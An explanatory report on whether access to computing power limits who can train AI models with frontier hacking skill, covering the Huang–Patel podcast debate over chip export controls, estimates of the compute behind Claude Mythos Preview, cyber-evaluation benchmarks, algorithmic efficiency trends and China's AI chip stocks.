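# Does access to computing power limit who can build AI with dangerous hacking skills, and what can chip export controls do about it?

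## What is the dispute, and what must be understood first?

Chip export controls are government rules about which computer chips companies may sell abroad, and to whom. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that run artificial intelligence, mainly to slow China's progress, and people in Washington and the industry still argue over them. One reason for keeping them became more pressing during 2026, when AI models got good at hacking. A model's offensive cyber capability is its ability to find flaws in software, write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and carry out attacks on networks. Developers build such models with a great deal of compute, the computing work that AI chips do. If a dangerous model takes more compute than most developers can get, a government that controls the chips has some influence over who builds one, but it loses most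 of that influence if an ordinary amount is enough.

The question came to a head over one model. On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from general release. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch statement, the company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, some of them in every major operating system and web browser. One had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, Nvidia among them, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could start repairs before other developers had models as capable. (In October it opened a wider programme for vetted security professionals, by then with newer models.)

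### Huang's argument and Patel's replies

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 15 April. Patel asked whether it would threaten American security if Chinese labs had the chips to train a model like Anthropic's Mythos and run millions of copies of it. Huang answered that Anthropic had used "fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it", and that compute of that type and quantity was "abundantly available in China".

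Much of Huang's case is about energy. Many chips can share one AI computing job, so a country with weaker chips can use four or ten times as many if it can power them. Huang said China has spare electricity and empty data centres with the power connected, and that it makes 60% or more of the world's "mainstream" chips. Its AI chips are made with a 7-nanometre process (the number labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller is newer). Huang called such chips "essentially Hopper", referring to the Nvidia generation that he said developers had used to train most of today's models. Nvidia works hard to improve performance per watt, but Huang saw little reason to care about this where electricity is nearly free. He added that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, had just had a record year, had shipped "millions" of chips and knew how to network them.

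Huang also said that China had half of the world's AI researchers and that most advances in AI came from better algorithms, not better hardware. He concluded that China had already passed whatever threshold Patel was worried about, and that the safest course was for American and Chinese researchers to talk and agree on what not to use AI for. He argued that refusing to sell chips to China would only give Huawei the world's second-largest computing market, and that in time the world's open models would run best on Chinese hardware.

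Patel, who said he was playing devil's advocate, granted that China could eventually train a model like Mythos, but he argued that timing and quantity matter. He cited estimates that China has about a tenth of America's computing capacity, because other export controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of its factories. With more compute, he said, American labs get there first, so Anthropic could hold its model back while companies patched their software. Compute also matters after training, because each AI hacker needs chips to run on and a million are more dangerous than a thousand. Leaders of Chinese labs themselves say that they lack compute. Patel also rejected the idea of a threshold, arguing that any additional compute lets a developer train a better model.

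Huang conceded part of the argument, though he didn't present it that way. Patel asked why having better chips would help Nvidia beat Huawei in China if China would do just as well without them. Huang replied that buyers with no better choice take the only one they have, and that Nvidia's chips were better mainly because they were easier to program. Then he said: "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" Asked directly whether selling chips had a potential downside, he described the downside of not selling them. He also said America had 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. That is consistent with the claim that China has abundant compute only if training a model like Mythos takes a small fraction of what America has, and Huang gave no figure for it. He may well have known something about the amount, since Nvidia supplies Anthropic. But Patel pointed out that Anthropic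 also runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips, so Nvidia's orders would not show the whole amount.

### What the chips do

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which the developer adjusts until the model produces useful text. Most of the adjusting traditionally happens in pre-training. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text and code, and after each batch of predictions the training software shifts the parameters to reduce the error. As a rule of thumb, each token takes about six floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per active parameter, two for the prediction and four for the correction. A developer runs through trillions of tokens, and the total number of FLOPs measures the size of the training run. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so the developer needs a cluster, meaning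 many chips networked closely enough to train one model together. Ordinary training methods don't work on the same number of chips scattered across a country's server rooms.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer gives the model tasks, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, lets it make many attempts, and adjusts its parameters to make the kinds of attempts that worked more likely. The developer needs chips both to run the model for each attempt, which can be long, and to adjust the parameters. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in AI increasingly come from refinement after the initial training. Pre-training and reinforcement learning together make up a model's training compute.

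Running a finished model, called inference, takes only two operations per active parameter for each token, so one short answer needs very little computing power. But an agent moving through a network may use tens of millions of tokens, and running a thousand agents at once requires enough chips for all of them. The same chips can often handle both training and inference, so a developer with paying customers has to decide how many chips to divert from serving them to the next training run.

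None of these stages was designed to teach hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), security researchers at Anthropic, write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they did not explicitly train the model for these skills, which emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. On Anthropic's route, at least, a developer therefore needs enough compute to train a leading general-purpose model, because the hacking skills don't come from a separate, smaller training run. A developer who only wants a model that is better at programming may also get one that is better at hacking.

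### Three claims in one

Huang's answer runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- The compute needed to train a model like Mythos is modest in absolute terms.
- Rival developers, above all in China, already hold that much.
- More chips would therefore add nothing to their offensive capability.

Each can be true without the next. A training run can use a small share of the world's chips and still be out of reach for a particular company, which needs those chips in one cluster, free of customer work, for weeks or months. National totals like the ones Huang quoted don't show whether a company has such a cluster. Companies also need compute beyond the final run, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, includes this point in a reply to Huang. China's many good researchers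 may therefore be a reason to expect that it would use additional chips well.

The weakest part of the argument seems to be the inference that if they have enough compute, more adds nothing. If a Chinese lab can already train a model equal to Mythos once, twice the chips would let it do so sooner, try more ideas that might fail, train a better model, or run twice as many copies. ChinaTalk replies that military organisations also never stop finding uses for more compute.

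Huang also made a second argument in the interview, though he didn't separate it from the first. If Huawei would replace every chip that Nvidia doesn't sell, then Nvidia's sales add nothing to China's computing power, however useful chips are. This argument depends on how many chips Chinese factories can make, and it could hold even if Mythos had taken a huge amount of compute. But it leaves out the effect on American buyers. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger thezvi objects that as long as Nvidia cannot meet all its demand, every chip it sells to China is one that an American buyer goes without.

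### Two tests of hacking skill

To say that a developer has matched Mythos, one needs some way to measure it. Two tests do much of that work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network, for testing whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover of a company's network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the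 attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

The range is easier than a real target in some important ways. Nobody is defending the network, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI interprets the results to mean that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, and that the test doesn't show how well it would do against good defences.

ExploitBench goes deep where the range goes wide. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, took 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. V8 is a hard target: Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a flaw, even after a fix exists. The model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that repairs it, but no example of an attack. It then has 300 turns, each one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. The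 scoring has sixteen separate achievements in five tiers:

1. run the faulty code
2. trigger the flaw, for instance by crashing the program
3. read and write memory inside V8's sandbox, the walled-off area where a web page's objects live
4. get out of the sandbox and reach the rest of the program's memory
5. take control of what the program does next, up to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code at all

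(Lee and Brumley number the tiers in reverse, with 1 at the top.) The scoring is automated and hard to cheat. For example, to check that a model can read memory outside the sandbox, the grading program hides a random number there and counts the attempt only if the model's code returns that number.

Mythos Preview reached arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main setting. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 21 when it adds a second setting, in which the model also received prompts about how to use its remaining turns. Among the eight publicly available models in Lee and Brumley's paper, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached arbitrary code execution, on a single flaw and only inside OpenAI's own command-line tool. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the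 results. Arbitrary code execution is the top tier, but it gives control of only one browser tab, not the whole computer.

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate skills, and Epoch AI, a research group, points out that an attacker needs both. ExploitBench supplies the flaw, so it measures only exploit writing. Most of the launch evidence on finding unknown flaws in real software came from Anthropic itself. However, Carlini and colleagues report that outside human experts under contract reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

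To test Huang's claim, this report defines frontier offensive capability as roughly this level on both tests. The threshold is fixed at April 2026, and the leading models have since passed it. Chinese models trail the American ones, but by August *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls and cyber security, reported that start-to-finish intrusion into a weakly defended company network was no longer limited to a few closed models. A developer can reach the April threshold and still be well behind the leaders, so Huang could be right about matching Mythos while Patel was right about the value of being ahead.

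### Who gains from which answer

The chipmaker Nvidia earned about 93% of its revenue from its data centre business in the quarter to October 2026, or $107.6 billion of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The company assumes no sales of data centre compute to China in its forecast for the following quarter, according to a summary of the filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so a reopened Chinese market would bring almost entirely new income. Jensen Huang can no longer argue for reopening it as Nvidia's chief executive. The company announced on 12 November that he had resigned from that post and left the board, as Xinhua also reported in *Jensen Huang resigns as president, CEO, board member of NVIDIA* (2026). Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over in the interim.

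Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and has accused Chinese rivals of copying capabilities from its models, as Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* recounts. It also buys chips, so it has reason to prefer that fewer go elsewhere. Its launch statement for Mythos cited the model's hacking skill as another reason for America and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already compared selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", in a television interview quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says allowing Nvidia H200 sales to China is like*. In an earlier quarrel over the controls, which Fortune covered, Nvidia accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI".

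The Star's *Nvidia's Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue* (2026) also reports that Nvidia is investing $10 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to taking up to a gigawatt of computing capacity from Nvidia. So when Huang played down what it took to build Mythos, he was talking about the product of a customer in which Nvidia was investing.

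## How much compute does training such a model take, and how fast is that falling?

Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train Mythos Preview. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes a measure of how the company divides its compute among uses, but those shares don't give the size of one training run. Epoch AI's database of training compute has limited data on closed frontier models released since early 2025, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The figures quoted for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are therefore outsiders' estimates.

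### Estimating a training run from outside

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database, describes two main methods. If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of its training data, anyone can count the operations with the rule of six FLOPs per active parameter and token. Epoch prefers this method where it works. For a closed model the usual route is through the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

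The third term is needed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so they never run at peak speed for long.

One forum estimate for Mythos goes like this. In late 2025 a leading AI company had roughly 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity for everything it did. Suppose Anthropic put 300 megawatts of that into one run. That is enough for about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If the run achieves 40% of that and lasts 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds, then

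200,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The same run takes 432 million chip-hours, which at $2 each cost about $860 million.

None of these inputs comes from Mythos. The calculation estimates how much compute Anthropic could plausibly have used on one run and assumes it used that much. If Anthropic had found a way to train Mythos with a third as much compute, the estimate would be the same. The estimate is therefore weak evidence for or against Huang's claim that the amount was mundane, but it is useful as a rough upper bound.

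### How far off could it be?

The number of chips could easily be higher. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, reached the capacity of 300,000 H100s in June 2025 and about 500,000 by the end of the year. But Anthropic also had customers to serve, and nobody outside the company knows how many chips it set aside for Mythos.

An H100 performs half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, and Epoch counts each operation as one FLOP whatever its precision, so the estimate falls by half if Anthropic trained in 16-bit. The share of peak speed that the chips reached is better known. Epoch gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs, so 40% is unlikely to be far wrong.

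The 90-day training time is a guess. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It argues that a run of more than about nine months makes no economic sense, presumably because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. A longer run alone could therefore raise the total compute by up to a factor of three.

If training time is held at 90 days, the low end of the other inputs (200,000 chips, 16-bit arithmetic, 30% utilisation) gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the high end (500,000 chips, 8-bit arithmetic, 50% utilisation) gives about 4 × 10²⁷. Epoch would give a wider range. It labels an estimate "speculative" when it rests almost entirely on credible ranges for unreported inputs such as hardware and training time, and treats such estimates as accurate only to within a factor of 31 either way. For Mythos,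 that would mean a range from 4 × 10²⁵ to nearly 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The bottom of that range is harder to rule out than the top, which is impossible, or very nearly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts all of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Running all of that compute for nine months, at the speed and utilisation assumed above, would give only about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

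An estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos is about what one would expect from past trends, perhaps a little high. According to Epoch AI, the first model in its data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, which would bring it to at least 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by April 2026. Epoch AI also estimates from benchmark scores that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Applying the same growth rate to that figure also gives roughly 5 × 10²⁶, though Sonnet was a mid-sized model and Mythos is Anthropic's largest.

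The compute used to train GPT-5.5 is no easier to estimate. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure for European regulators, confirms that the model is not a fine-tune of an earlier one, so the total includes a full pre-training run. Forum writers disagree about whether that run was as large as Mythos's.

### The final run and everything around it

The forum figure covers pre-training only, and Anthropic then had to put Mythos through reinforcement learning. The FLOP count understates the chip time this stage takes, because much of the work is generating attempts token by token, which uses chips inefficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that developers achieve only 5 to 20% of peak speed in reinforcement learning (an appendix gives 1 to 10%). At 5 to 20%, spending as many chip-hours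 on reinforcement learning as on pre-training would double Anthropic's bill but add only an eighth to a half to the FLOP count.

Most of the spending, though, comes before the final run. Developers test ideas at small scale, generate training data, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu compared three companies' total spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs for those companies' released models, counting reinforcement learning as part of the final run.

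| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. The MiniMax share is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training total comes from one video model, whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess within a factor of ten. Without the company's video models, the share drops to about 12%. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably make up a larger share of operations. Still, it would be surprising if Anthropic were very different.

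If the final run for Mythos cost $860 million and was 10 to 23% of the research compute behind it, the whole effort cost roughly $4 billion to $9 billion. The upper figure can't be right for a single year. Based on reporting in The Information, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on research compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion, which also paid for several other models. Either the run cost less than $860 million or Anthropic put a larger share of its compute into it than OpenAI put into its final runs in 2024. The programme that led to Mythos still clearly cost billions.

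Anthropic's compute spending has since grown very fast. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and less than a third for serving customers. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $860 million in about eight days.

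A chipmaker like Huang could reasonably call this much compute "mundane". A run on 200,000 H100s would have used about a sixth of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025, and just over 1% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch thinks were operating worldwide. But this much compute was unusual until recently. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, calls 10²⁷ FLOP "staggering". The final run alone would also have cost six times what MiniMax spent on all its research compute in a year, and four times what Z.ai spent.

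Most of Anthropic's research compute probably went into finding out what to run. Denain and Wu point out that a company following the leaders may be able to skip part of this work. It can read publications, hear rumours, study how a finished model behaves, train on that model's outputs, or learn that something is possible and concentrate on it. If so, followers should put a larger share of their research compute into final training runs. MiniMax's share fits that prediction, but Z.ai's doesn't. With data from three companies and wide error bars, Denain and Wu don't claim to have settled the question.

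### How much the Chinese models took

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models and usually report the amount of training data, so for these models one can count the operations. Most are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. That part, the active parameters, determines the compute. With the figures that the developers report, the rule of six gives:

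| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute | Mythos estimate ÷ this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 360 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 400 |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | about 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 130 |

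These totals leave out reinforcement learning but are otherwise much more certain than any figure for Mythos. They are also consistent with Z.ai's spending. Its final training runs cost about $27 million over the year that Denain and Wu examined. At the midpoints of their ranges for price and utilisation, that buys about 10²⁵ FLOP across all of the company's models.

The largest of these runs used about a hundredth of the compute in the forum estimate for Mythos. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, Anthropic used more than ten times as much compute as that run. The newer Chinese models are unlikely to have closed the gap simply by using more compute. For Kimi K3 to match 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, its developer Moonshot would have had to increase K2's training compute 400-fold, while the compute used in the industry's largest runs grows four- or fivefold a year. Z.ai would have needed a 180-fold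 increase between GLM-5 and GLM-5.2. A budget of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP is enough to train a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters on about 170 trillion tokens, which is roughly 25 times the active parameters of DeepSeek V4 Pro and five times the data.

On this evidence, a Chinese lab that reached Mythos's hacking skill in 2026 almost certainly used far less than 10²⁷ FLOP. The evidence doesn't show that a developer needs that much compute to reach it.

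### Why the requirement falls

The compute needed for a given level of capability shrinks every year, because researchers find better model designs, better training data and better ways of adjusting the parameters. The simplest way to describe this is

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

where C₀ is the compute that the first developer needed, t is the number of years since, and r is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If r is 3, a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP takes 4 × 10²⁶ a year later and about 1.3 × 10²⁶ after two years.

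The value of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text, and fitted a curve to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. The compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a factor of about 5.3 to 1.8 a year. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to progress over the period than better algorithms did.

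That measurement covers only pre-training, and it ends before reinforcement learning became a large part of how developers build models. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. It estimates that the compute used by the smallest training run to have reached a given score on a general index of AI capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Scher called it a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. It also measures something broader, because a small model trained on a larger one's outputs counts as a gain in efficiency even though the larger model had to exist first. That broader rate is arguably the relevant one for a developer trying to catch up.

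The choice of r makes an enormous difference. Starting from 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in April 2026:

| Yearly gain r | December 2026 | April 2027 | April 2028 | When a run the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro's is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2034 |
| 3 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 2030 |
| 16 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | early 2028 |
| 60 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²³ | mid-2027 |

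The last column assumes that the developer's own runs never grow, so it is a slow case. The highest rates probably won't last, since at r = 60 training a Mythos-level model would by April 2028 take a tenth of the compute that DeepSeek-V3 took in 2024. All the rates come from text prediction and indices of general ability. None were measured on hacking, and the compute needed to train a model to write exploits could fall faster or slower.

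Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's only months earlier, yet GPT-5 was the better model. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training were a better use of compute than a larger pre-training run. The final run needed less compute partly because OpenAI spent more on finding out how to reduce it, with its total spending on research compute rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch therefore thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall than GPT-4.5 did.

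AI chips have also historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together with r = 3, that would cut the cost of the $860 million run to under $60 million in two years. But buyers haven't seen the hardware saving lately, as the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

### Do the gains appear only at large scale?

The formula treats r as one number for everybody, but Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a serious problem with that in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho's results imply that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without important innovations from those years, and found that these innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

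Their proposed explanation is that some innovations help more in larger training runs. The main example is the transformer, the design behind all the models discussed here. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design it replaced, at several sizes, and the transformer's advantage kept growing with compute. When they extrapolate that advantage to the size of frontier runs, it accounts for most of the missing gain, and the total gain comes to 6,930. Most of the other innovations they tested gave about the same benefit at every scale.

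If this is right, small developers have gained much less from better algorithms than the usual figure suggests. Every Chinese lab has already switched to transformers, and the gain from that switch can't be repeated. If the threefold yearly improvement came largely from that switch, it is a poor guide to 2027 unless a comparable advance appears.

In a forum exchange under the heading *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, one objection is that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six of more than forty innovations. One of the paper's authors replied that both their work and Ho's stop in the first half of 2023. The author agreed that later advances are important, naming reinforcement learning, the Muon optimiser (a newer method of adjusting parameters) and MLA (a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts), but said they were outside the paper's scope. Data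 from the exchange also show that the share of peak speed that developers achieve varied by less than a factor of two over six years, so better use of the chips can't explain much of the progress either.

The older measurements could therefore overestimate or underestimate future gains. Gundlach's work suggests that a steady threefold gain was never available to everyone, while Scher's suggests that followers have done much better than that since 2023. These findings are compatible because they cover different years and Scher counts the benefit of copying. The Chinese runs in the table above fit Scher's finding better, though how well those models hack is a separate question.

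### Who benefits when training gets cheaper

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that a falling compute requirement has two effects. More developers can reach a given capability, which they call the access effect. Every developer, including the richest, can also reach a higher capability with the compute it has, which they call the performance effect. Because of this second effect, a falling requirement does not necessarily erode the advantage of whoever has the most compute.

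With the earlier numbers and r = 3, a follower with 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP can train a model like Mythos by April 2028, reaching the point where the leader was two years before. If the leader has meanwhile kept increasing its training compute fourfold a year, it now trains with 16 times the compute and gets nine times as much out of each FLOP, so its run is worth 144 times the original one. If both sides increase their compute at the same rate and have the same algorithms, the ratio between their runs in effective compute never changes, however efficient training becomes.

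For a fixed danger, the access effect matters more. A model that can break into a poorly defended company can do so whether or not somebody else has a better one, and each year more developers can build such a model. In a contest, such as one between attackers and defenders who each have a model, the performance effect may matter more. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the developers with the most compute will usually discover a dangerous capability first, and that governments should use the time before it spreads to prepare defences. Anthropic did something close to this when it gave Mythos to the makers of critical software before anyone else had an equally capable model.

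The argument depends on assumptions that may not hold. The access effect slows if the leader keeps its best ideas secret, and speeds up if followers train on the leader's outputs. If a skill has a ceiling, more compute stops helping the leader once it reaches that ceiling, and followers catch up. Finding flaws in a particular piece of software might have such a ceiling because the number of flaws is finite, although new code keeps adding more.

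The leading developers also can't quadruple their compute every year forever. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch's illustration, if their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% of the total within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as factories and power stations allow. Training runs have also been getting longer, which has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but they will reach the nine-month limit around 2027.

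Meanwhile, the number of large training runs keeps rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch extrapolates to about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. At r = 3, a model like Mythos would take slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train in April 2028.

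## Which developers can get that much compute?

According to the forum estimate, Anthropic needed about 200,000 H100s for 90 days to train Mythos, or 18 million H100-days. Estimates of developers' chip stocks usually use H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its theoretical 8-bit operations per second relative to an H100. Dividing 18 million by a developer's stock gives the number of days such a run would take if the developer used all its chips.

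### The American labs

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute the best-equipped developers were using at the end of 2025. The figure for xAI, now part of SpaceX, is a rougher estimate from Epoch AI's earlier work.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Days for 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 10 |
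| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 11 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 15 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 18 |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | not given | about 28 |

The OpenAI figure is the most reliable, because the company disclosed its capacity, 1.9 gigawatts. For Anthropic, Epoch starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors how much capacity it thought Anthropic had. This is a competitor's estimate, but it fits what Epoch knows about the sites Amazon built for Anthropic. Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their chips between frontier AI and jobs like choosing adverts, and Epoch uses the word "vibe-sy" for its own estimate of Meta's split.

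These companies also have the chips in one place. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Anthropic had in total at the end of 2025. A lab with enough money can also rent another company's cluster. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

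### How much does China have?

The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up chips from four sources.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
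| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The legal purchases are the best-known part because the sellers are public companies. Almost half of the compute bought legally is in H20s, which Nvidia designed for China. An H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200 but plenty of memory bandwidth, which makes it good for serving models to users but poor for training them.

ChinaTalk estimated the number of smuggled and rented chips with simulations that repeatedly draw each unknown from a range of plausible values. A single news story can change the estimates a lot. The median for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after reports of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the computing power China's models need for training and serving, and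 also arrived at about 2.8 million.

ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million chips inside China, and other figures agree fairly well. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a higher median for smuggled chips, 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) reports an official figure for June 2025 equal to about 800,000 H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that gives a figure twice as large for the end of 2025. If that figure also refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

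So all the AI chips inside China had, on paper, about as much computing power as OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Tao also cites Epoch's estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, and the think tank RAND's view that the gap in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. Huang's figure of 100 times as much compute in America as anywhere else was far too high, and the tenfold gap that Patel cited was much closer.

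It is harder to say how much computing power China added in 2026. One forum forecast put it at the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s, 60% of it from legally imported H200s. But according to AI Central, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had recorded no revenue from H200 sales to China by April. American rules required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. The forecast's figure for Huawei, about 200,000 H100-equivalents, was probably too low. Epoch AI expects 880,000, partly because Huawei has started making a chip that doesn't need the scarcest kind of memory.

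### Why the total isn't a cluster

Dozens of Chinese developers share these chips and use many of them to serve customers. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman calculated in July 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips could in theory do 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, enough for eight training runs of the size estimated for Mythos. They still thought the chips were not enough to train leading models, because they were split among many developers and large Ascend clusters had performed poorly.

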